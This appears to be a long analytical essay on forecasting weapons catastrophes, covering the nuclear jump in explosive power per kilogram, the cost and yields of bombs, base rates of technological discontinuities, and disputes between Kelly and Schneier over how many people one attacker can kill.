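Explosive power per kilogram is a single physical quantity, so it avoids the weighting problem of lethality scores, which require someone to decide how many riflemen equal a tank. Engineers express it as the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion of one kilogram of another explosive. TNT has a factor of 1 by definition, and gunpowder about a half. The factor varies somewhat with the test, since an explosive that cuts steel better than another may produce a weaker shock wave, but this variation is tiny compared with the jump to nuclear weapons in 1945.

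### A jump of seven thousand years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts that jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts is a research group that collects cases of sudden technological change, mainly as evidence about how AI might develop. It calls a jump above a past trend a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

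For explosives, AI Impacts assumed exponential growth. Three entries in its data determine the result.

| Explosive | Date | Relative effectiveness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | about 800 | 0.5 |
| Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before the bomb | 1942 | 1.85 |
| Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb | 1945 | 4,500 |

From gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the factor rose 3.7-fold in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years. Fat Man's factor was about 2,430 times that of hexanitrobenzene, an increase of 11.25 doublings that would have taken about 6,805 years at the old pace. It took three years, from 1942 to 1945, so Fat Man came about 6,802 years earlier than the old pace would have predicted.

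The data set has only five explosives from before the bomb. AI Impacts calculates the average rate from the first and last of these rather than fitting a line to all five, so the middle three do not affect the result. It argues that any missing explosives would also have factors of roughly 1 to 3, so including them could hardly change it.

The assumed shape of the trend matters much more. AI Impacts reports that a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. An exponential that starts with nitroglycerine in 1847, at a factor of 1.54, gives about 4,000 years, while a straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene gives 3.8 million. The number of years also depends on how slowly chemists had been progressing. On the small-arms curve of Kott and colleagues, which was doubling every 22 years by 2015, a 2,430-fold jump would equal only about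 250 years of progress. "Seven thousand years" is therefore a poor guide to how destructive the bomb was, and the 2,430-fold increase is more reliable.

If anything, that increase is too low, because AI Impacts divided Fat Man's yield by the weight of the whole bomb but counted only the weight of the explosive for everything earlier. Grand Slam, the heaviest British bomb of the war, weighed 9.9 tonnes and had the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT, a ratio of 0.66. Comparing whole bombs raises the jump to about 6,800-fold, though this adds only 900 years of progress on the exponential trend.

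Forecasts from this series depend heavily on whether they include the nuclear point. Without it, the exponential trend predicts a relative effectiveness factor of about 2.1 for 2045. An exponential drawn from gunpowder to Fat Man doubles every 87 years and predicts about 10,000. It also implies that explosives in 1900 were some 3,100 times as powerful as TNT, but the best were less than twice as powerful. Neither curve fits what happened after Fat Man. According to Wikipedia's *Nuclear weapon yield*, the American W56 warhead, which entered service in the 1960s, yielded 4.96 kilotons per kilogram. That is a factor of nearly 5 million, about 1,100 times Fat Man's, and designers reached it in under twenty years. Progress then stopped, and the lighter warheads in today's arsenals tend to have lower yield-to-weight ratios. No single trend line fits a thousand years of very slow growth, a jump,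 two decades of extremely fast growth and a plateau.

### Why the first bomb was so powerful

AI Impacts argues that, at face value, nuclear weapons brought a sudden leap in explosive power because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. It doubts that the leap is explained by a threshold, though people often cite nuclear weapons as an example of what a threshold can do, since a chain reaction dies out when there is too little material and runs away when there is enough. AI Impacts expects a similar leap in how densely people can store energy if nuclear fuels ever replace chemical ones, even though nothing explodes in that case.

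*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2015) lists the energy per kilogram of chemical and nuclear sources. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the highest chemical entry, holds 142. The lowest nuclear entry, the radioactive decay of tritium, holds about 584,000, roughly 4,000 times as much as hydrogen, and nothing in the table falls between them. Uranium in a breeder reactor holds about 81 million. Per kilogram of the bomb's full weight, Fat Man released 4,500 times as much energy as TNT, though this was only roughly one four-thousandth of the energy available from the same weight of uranium.

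Grace thinks the energy gap made a large jump possible but does not fully explain it. Jet-propelled cars can in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, yet the first ones to hold the land speed record beat the old record only slightly, and jet cars then kept improving. Nuclear weapons could have followed the same course, starting with a bomb no better than dynamite. She argues that the critical mass prevented this, because a bomb with too little material, or one that let too many neutrons escape, would not have produced a nuclear explosion at all. She calls her guesses speculative and says she is no expert.

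The essayist Gwern objected in a comment that very small nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, well within the range of large conventional explosions. Another commenter replied that Grace was probably thinking of power per kilogram, and the objection is much weaker on that measure. The Davy Crockett projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it released nearly 300 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. If it had been the first nuclear weapon, the discontinuity would still have been about 4,400 years. The commenter left open whether a weak bomb would have been any easier for the United States to build in 1945.

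The choice between these explanations affects which future technologies a forecaster should worry about. The evidence favours the energy gap as the cause of the jump of 1945. If that is right, nuclear weapons are a precedent for very few other technologies, because new sources of energy are extremely rare. They would be a precedent for many more if the threshold caused the jump, because thresholds are common. Epidemics, for example, have one, since a pathogen spreads widely only if each case infects more than one other person on average.

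### The cost of a ton of explosive power

Nuclear weapons look much less remarkable when measured by cost. AI Impacts compared the cost of explosives per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average including the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
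| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

On these figures, a ton of explosive power from the first atomic bombs cost 60 per cent more than a ton of TNT, even excluding the cost of the factories. AI Impacts concludes that nuclear weapons brought no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. It does not measure a discontinuity because it has no long-run price trend for explosives.

The data are very weak, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The figure of $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked Charles Sweeney, the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before takeoff whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. AI Impacts converted this to $335 million and divided by 20,000 tons. For the average, it divided a Brookings Institution estimate of $20 billion for the Manhattan Project by the combined yield of nine bombs, a number it took from a question-and-answer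 website that cites a specialist history. The price of TNT is listed under 1920, but the footnote cites congressional hearings on a spending bill for 1918. If 44 cents a pound was the 1918 price, adjusting for inflation from that year would raise the TNT figure by about a third, to roughly $14,000, and the atomic bomb would cost only about 20 per cent more. The conventional prices also cover only the explosive, while the nuclear ones cover a finished weapon.

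The $400 figure is no more reliable. It assumes that the United States would spend $60 billion on 3,000 weapons of 50 kilotons each, although some of these may have been refurbished old ones. Fifty kilotons is the yield of the B61-12, which replaces a bomb of up to 360 kilotons. At the older bomb's yield, the cost would have been about $56 a ton. Nielsen cites a Brookings estimate for another American weapon, the 1.2-megaton B83, that comes to about $8 a ton in 2023 dollars. He notes that electricity containing the same energy would cost several times as much. Cost per ton therefore fell enormously at some point after 1946, but the series has no entries between 1946 and 2013, so it cannot show when the fall happened or whether it was sudden.

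The first bombs cost roughly as much per ton of explosive yield as TNT, which may not be a coincidence. Grace suggests that the United States could have built them much more cheaply if it had taken longer, but that in wartime it was willing to keep paying for speed until the bombs were about as cost-effective as older weapons. About half the project's money went to enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, and other countries later built their first bombs for much less. If she is right, the price in 1945 reflected American urgency and is a poor guide to how cheaply a country could have made the bomb.

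A low cost per ton also doesn't put a weapon within reach of a small group. Anyone with $10,500 could in principle buy a single ton of TNT. The cheapest nuclear explosive of 1945 came in units of 20,000 tons. The government had to spend $20 billion, most of it on factories and fissile material, before it had one. For forecasting a single-action catastrophe, the minimum cost of a working weapon is more relevant than the cost per ton. Neither of AI Impacts' series includes that minimum or the size of the workforce.

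### The rise and fall of yields

The largest explosion anyone could produce kept growing after 1945. The idea of a hydrogen bomb dated from 1942, but Alex Wellerstein (2026) recounts in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb* that American officials treated it as a long-term project until September 1949, when they detected the first Soviet atomic test. A small group of scientists and administrators then began pushing for it. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in 1952 and the 15-megaton Castle Bravo in 1954. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba at 50 megatons, half of what its design allowed. Maximum yield had risen about 2,400-fold in 16 years, doubling every 17 months on average.

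A forecaster who extrapolated that rate from 1961 would have expected bombs of more than 6,000 megatons by 1971. No country has since tested a bomb larger than the Tsar Bomba, and the largest weapon in the recent American arsenal, the B83, has about one-fortieth of its yield.

Physics did not stop the growth in explosive power. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, writes that designers can make nuclear weapons almost as powerful as they like, though more powerful weapons are heavier. He found that the United States was interested in bombs of 50 to 100 megatons around the time of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere and so left no practical way to test such a bomb at full power.

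Large bombs are also wasteful. The distance at which a building collapses grows roughly as the cube root of yield, so the area of destruction grows as the two-thirds power. Wikipedia's article applies the cube root to destructive power itself, and it attributes the slow growth to much of the blast going where there is nothing to destroy. A 50-megaton bomb flattens about 14 times the area of a one-megaton bomb, so 14 one-megaton bombs would do the same damage with little more than a quarter of the explosive power. The Tsar Bomba weighed about 27 tonnes and needed a specially modified aircraft. Missiles made light warheads more valuable, particularly once one missile could carry several aimed at different targets, and with better guidance, warheads no longer needed high yields to make up for a wide miss.

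The same rule makes the early atomic bomb look even more expensive. The blast from a 20-kiloton bomb damages about the same area as 740 well-spaced one-ton charges. At $335 million, the bomb cost about $450,000 per charge replaced, compared with $10,500 for a ton of TNT. This comparison leaves out heat, radiation and the aircraft needed to deliver 740 separate charges, all of which favour the atomic bomb. On these figures, Fat Man is about 2,400 times better than its predecessors by weight, somewhat worse by cost per ton of TNT equivalent, and more than 40 times worse by cost per area of blast damage.

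Maximum yield therefore rose while governments wanted bigger bombs and fell when they no longer did. This makes it of limited use for forecasting what small groups would do. Armies gave up on very large bombs because they were an inefficient way to destroy particular targets, but people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might have no such reason to limit the size of their weapons.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1938

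In 1938 a forecaster with perfect records of chemical explosives would have seen that the factor was still below 2 and had been doubling every six centuries. The largest earlier advance, from gunpowder to nitroglycerine, had been roughly threefold. The forecaster would have had no reason from these data to expect a weapon thousands of times as powerful within seven years. More data on chemical explosives would have increased the forecaster's confidence without improving the forecast.

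Physics offered better evidence about how powerful a nuclear explosive would be, but not about whether one would work. Scientists had known since the early 1900s that radioactive atoms release vastly more energy than the same weight of material in a chemical reaction, so they could have predicted that a working nuclear explosive would far surpass TNT. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know of an element that would sustain one, and Rutherford had publicly dismissed the whole idea. Chemists in Berlin did not split the uranium atom until December 1938, and according to Grace, it was about 1939 when physicists generally came to believe that a bomb was plausible.

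Nielsen emphasizes how absurd the bomb would have seemed without the theory. A person has to know a good deal about relativity, particle physics and branching processes to believe that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire and would have no reason to fear one. Yet a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen to feed the fire. The planet's long record without fires would be accurate, but the inhabitants could not learn about the danger from it without understanding the chemistry.

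Ignorance of this kind is hard to put into a forecast, but a forecaster can allow for it by giving a small probability to a very large jump. If someone in 1938 had given a 1 per cent chance to a working nuclear bomb by 1945, their median forecast for the best explosive would still have been a factor of about 2. Their average forecast, weighted by probability, would have been about 47, because a 1 per cent chance of 4,500 contributes 45. Anyone planning for disasters needs the average, but a trend line gives only the median. However, the 1 per cent comes from a judgment about physics, which forecasters cannot check against the series. A forecaster who gave 1 per cent to every speculative weapon would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

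Some jumps are easier to predict. In 1957 the first intercontinental ballistic missile cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) points out that somebody who followed rockets and aircraft separately could have predicted this. Rockets were improving faster, and a ballistic missile must travel many times faster than an aeroplane to reach another continent. The record for crossing the Atlantic was therefore bound to jump as soon as rockets had the range. Explosives had no equivalent trend, because there was no series of weak nuclear explosions before 1945 that grew stronger every year. The warning had to come from research papers and laboratory results. Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons rarely turn up by chance and usually come from searches guided by new understanding. If he is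 right, progress in the underlying science is a better warning sign than any record of existing weapons.

### How often technologies jump

A single jump in one series is weak evidence of how often jumps occur. The explosives data contain one in 1,145 years, a rate of 0.09 per cent a year. If jumps arrive at random and at a constant rate, that record is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any rate from about 0.002 to 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of another jump within thirty years could then be anywhere from less than one in a thousand to about one in seven. Even this range overstates how informative the data are, because people study explosives in this context for the famous jump they contain.

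AI Impacts assembled a larger reference class, which might do better. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to chess programs. A discontinuity counts as large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

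| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
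| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Nuclear weapons were the second-largest discontinuity among the trends studied, behind a pyramid. They were an extreme case but not a unique one, so a forecaster cannot dismiss the jump of 1945 as irrelevant to technology in general. About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average rate was 0.001 per trend per year, which gives any one trend about a 3 per cent chance of a discontinuity in thirty years.

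Some of the ten had little practical effect. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. AI Impacts also found that jumps were much more common in individual features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other kinds of measure. Its 16 series on product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 series. The two nuclear series fit this pattern, since power by weight is a feature and cost per ton is closer to overall value. A forecaster who checks enough measures will probably find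 one on which some weapon improved suddenly, whether or not the weapon became more dangerous.

The most serious objection to the survey is that AI Impacts chose its cases by looking for jumps. It asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and, according to Discover magazine, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. These efforts produced about ninety suggestions, of which about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts says that its cases are heavily skewed towards discontinuities, and it offers the 32 per cent only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some series were also short, so the survey may have missed earlier jumps.

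In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in sudden progress. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust discontinuity. That gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10 per cent, compared with AI Impacts' 32 per cent.

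Sempere's sample is less biased, but his measurements are cruder. He mostly judged each technology by reading its Wikipedia article, and he admits that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. His annual rates also depend heavily on the starting date. The average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years from the first mention of each technology, or about 0.1 per cent a year. The average falls to 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year, if we leave out printing and count from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later. Both averages include only technologies that eventually had a big discontinuity, so the rates are too high for technologies in general.

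A commenter on Sempere's post rejected the whole exercise, arguing that a historian with enough archives and variables can make almost any development look continuous. The commenter thought it better to ask whether the development was sudden for the people who had to respond. Europe's progress in building large ships may have been smooth, but it did not look that way to the Aztecs. The objection is sound when applied to weapons. The people of Hiroshima had no warning of the bomb that Manhattan Project scientists had spent several years developing. The years of progress in AI Impacts' tables measure how far a technology departed from its trend, not how much time potential victims had to prepare.

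Physics is a better guide than either survey to whether explosives will jump again. Converting matter completely into energy would release about 21.5 megatons per kilogram, some 4,300 times what the W56 achieved, and nothing could release more. Antimatter is the obvious way to do this, but nobody knows an easy way to make it. Explosive power by weight can therefore make at most one more jump on the scale of 1945, however often other technologies have jumped. This limit does not apply to the biological agent in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, which would kill billions of people but would never appear in this series because it has almost no explosive power.

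## How many people one person can kill

Lethality scores and explosive yields describe weapons, and the most powerful weapons need crews, factories and a government behind them. Kevin Kelly, whose remark Hanson added to his post, considers individuals instead. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay on his blog The Technium that he has since updated, he proposes as a "theorem" that an individual's power to kill others has not increased, even over 2,000 years. If he is right, a forecaster can largely ignore the steep rise in the power of artillery and bombs, because a lone attacker can't use any of it.

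### Kelly's evidence and his two causes

Kelly asked weapons experts how many enemies one person could kill alone. Their answer was several hundred, and the figure was about the same for fire, poison or a sunken boat as for machine guns and drones. He also reports that nobody on a long online list of rampage killers killed more than 100 people.

Those two ceilings differ severalfold, but Kelly treats them as the same finding. Both could be right, since the experts estimated what one person could do and the list records what people have done. Kelly was franker about the evidence in the older text of *Myth of the Lone Villain*, where he wrote that proper research would mean going through news reports of killings by one person, that he had not done this, and that readers should send him counter-examples. He also counts bringing down an aeroplane among the old methods, although nobody could do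 that 200 years ago.

Kelly gives two causes for the ceiling. The first is that people are hard to kill, so killing more of them at once takes a more complicated operation with more helpers. The second is that most people want no part in a massacre, so a plotter who needs many helpers will struggle to recruit them. Kelly offers no numbers, but this second effect could be strong. If each person a plotter approaches has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and going to the police, a plot that needs ten helpers gets through recruitment about 60 per cent of the time, one that needs 50 about 8 per cent of the time, and one that needs 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. Real plotters recruit brothers and old friends, so the true effect is probably smaller.

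Resistance also depends on whether the helpers know what they are helping with. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, lists the reasons construction workers gave for resigning from Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, where about a fifth of the construction workforce turned over every month. They cited illness, sick relatives, a move, another job, the draft, poor conditions and low pay. The list covers all the resignations and includes no objections to the bomb, because hardly any of the workers knew they were building one. A state at war can hire hundreds of thousands of people who never face the choice on which Kelly's second cause depends, but a small criminal group usually can't.

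Kelly's treatment of drones shows a weakness in the theorem. He expects armed drones to become capable of killing hundreds, and adds that if they ever kill thousands, hundreds of people will have worked on them. If he attributes a weapon's deaths to everyone who built it, almost no invention could increase an individual's power to kill, since complicated weapons always have many builders. The claim is testable only if he specifies in advance which contributors count. In his update, he allows that AI might one day replace an attacker's helpers, though he expects defenders to use the same AI to stop the attack.

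### The record of mass killings

Kelly's lower ceiling is wrong. In 2003 one arsonist killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner, killing the 149 others on board. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, which killed 216 others, to its relief first officer, though the Egyptian authorities disputed this. Kelly's higher ceiling of several hundred holds, because in no well-established case has a person acting entirely alone killed many more than 200 people.

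Small teams have killed more people in total, but not many more per attacker. The table lists some of the best-known cases and counts as attackers only the people who carried out the attack.

| Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremerhaven dock bombing, 1875 | 1 | 81–83 | 81–83 |
| Sofia cathedral bombing, 1925 | 4 | 213 | 53 |
| Ohio Penitentiary fire, 1930 | 3 | 320–322 | 107 |
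| Abadan cinema fire, 1978 | 4 | 377–470 | 94–118 |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 2 | 168 | 84 |
| Nairobi embassy bombing, 1998 | 2 | 213 | 107 |
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
| Daegu subway fire, 2003 | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| Germanwings crash, 2015 | 1 | 149 | 149 |
| Moscow concert hall attack, 2024 | 4 | 151 | 38 |

These are famous disasters rather than a representative sample, so they cannot establish a trend. But the worst attacks stayed within a narrow range of about 40 to 200 deaths per attacker over 150 years, even as armies' weapons changed greatly.

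The number of people one person can kill seems to depend less on the weapon than on the place. A man on the Philippine island of Siquijor killed 32 people with hand weapons at some time before 1905, and the gunman who fired on a concert in Las Vegas in 2017 killed 60. Dupuy's index rises 39-fold from the sword to the magazine rifle, but the death toll of the worst lone killing rises less than twofold from blades to modern guns. Most tolls above 100 come from fires, bombs and crashes in places where many people were shut in together. Technology has enlarged such places. Whoever controls an airliner can kill a few hundred people, far more than a stagecoach could carry, though passenger ships also carried that many. The man behind the Bremerhaven explosion had meant his bomb to sink a passenger liner at sea, but it went off early on the dock.

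The record before the 19th century is far too thin to support the words "2,000 years". One widely used compilation lists the deadliest cases for each region and method, more than 200 in all. Only one of them, at Senlis in France in 1789, happened before 1850. Its fuller list of religious and political killings in Asia begins with the stabbing of a caliph in Medina in 644 and then skips to 1930. That gap of almost 1,300 years reflects poor records. Chroniclers wrote down the murder of a caliph, but few people would have recorded a man burning down a crowded inn. Even for recent decades, coverage is better in countries with many newspapers.

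Population growth also complicates the comparison. The world has about thirty times as many people as it had 2,000 years ago, and so presumably many more would-be killers. With more attempts, the record death toll could rise even if nobody's power to kill had changed. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Kelly's. For about 150 years, the highest death toll from a single attack by one person has stayed between roughly 80 and 220.

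### Schneier's opposing view

In *When Technology Overtakes Security* (2013), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that attackers' power grows with technology. As guns become more harmful and explosions bigger, a single attacker or a small group can cause more destruction than ever before. Attackers also tend to benefit from a new technology before defenders do, because they are nimble and unconstrained by bureaucracy or law. He thinks a hobbyist will eventually be able to set off a nuclear weapon or print a lethal virus, and that once enough people have such power, someone will almost certainly use it.

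Kelly says that his theorem holds for the same reasons that violence in general has declined, and cites the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), Schneier accepts Pinker's figures but points out that they describe the average person with average technology, while he is concerned about the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. This is a good answer to Kelly, because the worst case can get worse even if the average improves for centuries.

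Schneier also writes that his trend seems to be exponential, but he has no more data than Kelly. He plots nothing and does not say what quantity is growing. Dupuy's scores and the explosives series support his premise but not his conclusion about single attackers, because almost all of the growth is in weapons that one person cannot make or operate. An exponential curve through the lone-attacker death tolls of 1875 and 1999 would double about every 90 years and take more than a thousand years to reach a million deaths. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but these two do not support a fast rise.

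His best evidence is the attack of 11 September 2001, in which 19 men killed several times as many people as any earlier small team in the table. No team of that size has killed close to that many people in the quarter of a century since, though a forecaster in 2002 could reasonably have seen the attack as the start of a trend.

A flat death toll doesn't refute Schneier either. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that the number of people who die in wars does not measure the balance between attack and defence. If attackers and defenders both improve, deaths can stay level while the potential damage from a failure of defence keeps growing. Kelly nearly agrees, writing that society works to remove the options for mass destruction as each technology matures, for example by keeping things that explode away from homes. Much of his disagreement with Schneier is therefore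 about whether defenders will keep up, which past deaths can't settle.

### Deaths per participant

Kelly suspects that his theorem holds for teams as well as individuals, and he tests it by dividing deaths by the number of people involved. For 11 September, he divides 3,000 deaths by 19 hijackers and gives the result as at most 150 each, although it is more than 157. He notes that the figure falls if we include Al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters. It would be about 30 if 100 people were involved in the plot, and about six if 500 were.

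He divides 100,000 to 400,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the Manhattan Project's 130,000 employees and gets roughly one death per employee. His upper figure for deaths is well above the usual estimates. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, whose figures the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga reproduces, estimates that 90,000 to 140,000 people died in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within about four months, or 150,000 to 220,000 together. The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) lists counts for Nagasaki alone that range from 23,753 dead (Japanese government, 1949) to the Foundation's 80,000.

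That threefold disagreement is much smaller than the disagreement over which people to divide by. Kelly's 130,000 is close to the project's peak employment of 125,310, which Wellerstein took from a once-secret personnel report. Many more people took part, because turnover was high. Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 up to August 1945, assuming that the project replaced 17 per cent of its workforce each month. He also reads about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 from a graph, though that figure may count some people twice. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 over five years.

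| People counted | Number | Deaths per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired by the end of 1946 | 610,000 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Everyone hired by August 1945 | 485,000 | 0.31–0.45 |
| Employees at the peak | 125,310 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Men aboard the two bombers | 25 | 6,000–8,800 |
| The person who gave the order | 1 | 150,000–220,000 |

The same deaths produce a ratio of less than a half or more than 150,000, depending on who is counted. A commenter on Wellerstein's post argued for including suppliers, builders and security staff, perhaps a tenth of the American workforce, which would lower the ratio further, to about 0.03. Including the weather, observation and reserve aircraft would make the ratio for aircrew several times smaller. It is also unclear who "gave the order", since President Truman approved the use of the bomb but General Thomas Handy signed the written order.

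Kelly's conclusion that teams have not become deadlier depends on counting participants inconsistently. He counts the people who made the atomic bombs, but for 11 September he counts only the hijackers. Their weapons were four airliners built by Boeing, which employed about 200,000 people. If we count only the people who used the weapons in both cases, the bombs killed roughly 40 to 55 times as many people per participant as the hijackers did. If we count the makers in both cases, the bombs killed 20 to 30 times as many per participant, though this comparison is loose because Boeing's employees were also building thousands of other aircraft.

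The ratio also depends on how often people use the weapon, so a low ratio may reflect a decision to stop using it. If the United States had dropped ten bombs with similar results, the workforce would have been nearly the same size, and deaths per employee would have been about five times as high. If the war had ended in July, the ratio would have been zero.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney coined the word "omniviolence" for a world in which anyone can attack anyone. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* explains his idea with the inverse ratio, killers divided by killed. It reports that this ratio is falling, which means that deaths per participant are rising, whereas Kelly suspects that in war they are dropping. Kelly admits that he has not done the calculation, and the article supports its trend with a hypothetical from the computer scientist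 Stuart Russell, in which three people launch a swarm of armed drones that kills a million. That would be about 333,000 deaths per participant, over 2,000 times the figure for 11 September, but only if the count excludes the workers who made the millions of drones.

### Whom a forecaster should count

The number of people an attacker would still have to recruit depends on how the attacker gets the weapon. Someone who has to invent it needs people to do the research and build the factory. Someone who copies it can skip the research. A thief needs neither researchers nor factories, but has to get past the guards. An attacker who already has the weapon needs only people to operate it.

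Only the full workforce count is suitable for judging whether a small group could have produced an atomic bomb from nothing in 1942, and no such group could have come close. The count is much less informative about later years, because nobody has to invent the bomb again.

The Nth Country Experiment shows how much easier it can be to invent something a second time. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore hired a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only published information. In less than three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought credible. The first design had taken a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos, including some of the best physicists alive.

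This is less alarming than it sounds because nearly all of the Manhattan Project's workers were building or running the plants that produced the bomb's fuel. Los Alamos and its related sites are barely visible on Wellerstein's employment graph. If they had 2,000 people, that would be under 2 per cent of the peak workforce. The Livermore physicists worked on paper and never had to obtain fuel. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, yet by estimates that Wellerstein cites it used about 600,000 people. Knowledge made a copy much easier to design but hardly reduced the work of building it. The same experiment would have been far more alarming for a weapon whose main obstacle is knowledge.

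Theft has the same effect as buying a finished product, and the 11 September attacks are the clearest example. The hijackers paid for some flying lessons and took airliners that a vast industry had spent decades developing. No group is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon, so the corresponding figure for a stolen bomb isn't based on any actual cases.

Forecasts should treat the difficulty of getting a weapon separately from the damage it does. In the formula *N* × *q* × *d*, the number of groups with the means, *N*, should reflect how hard it is to invent, copy, buy or steal the weapon, and the deaths per act, *d*, should reflect what its operators can do with it. Dividing Hiroshima's dead by the number of Manhattan Project workers mixes the two. The result is less than one death per worker, but this isn't reassuring, because it would be just as low if the finished bombs were easy to steal.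 Counting deaths per person giving the order has the opposite problem and overstates the danger. Truman could cause 150,000 deaths with a decision because he commanded a government, while a single-action catastrophe is by definition caused by people who do not.

### A rifle and a bomb at the same price

Lethality can also be measured relative to cost. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a 2018 post by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, who had plotted Dupuy's Theoretical Lethality Index and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But relative to cost, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon scored about the same. He added that heavy weapons need big support teams, and concluded, "I have not found any strong trend in small actor damage."

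Sandberg did not show his calculations in the post, but a rough check is possible. If each gun cost $500, Dupuy's 1903 magazine rifle would score about 1.6 points per dollar and his Second World War machine gun about 36, and an AK-47 would fall somewhere between them. A 20-kiloton bomb at the $335 million implied by Sweeney's anecdote scores about 0.14, and a one-megaton weapon at the price per ton of the American B83 scores nearly 70. The ranges for guns and nuclear weapons overlap, so Sandberg may well be right, but the nuclear figures alone differ by a factor of almost 500.

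Specialists have been wary of this kind of calculation. *Cost and Lethality*, a 2001 forum post that The Dupuy Institute later republished, says its author had never seen an analysis that compared lethality with cost. It warns that the index is a scoring system for a combat model and was not meant for other uses. It also lists expenses that a weapon's price leaves out, including training, transport, intelligence and, above all, personnel, the largest single item in the American defence budget.

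For small groups, the most important factor that lethality per dollar omits is personnel. The price of one early atomic bomb would buy 670,000 rifles at $500 each, but using them all would take 670,000 people willing to fire them, while the bomb needs only a crew. Two weapons can be equally lethal per dollar even if one requires tens of thousands of times as many people willing to kill, who are the scarce resource if Kelly is right about resistance.

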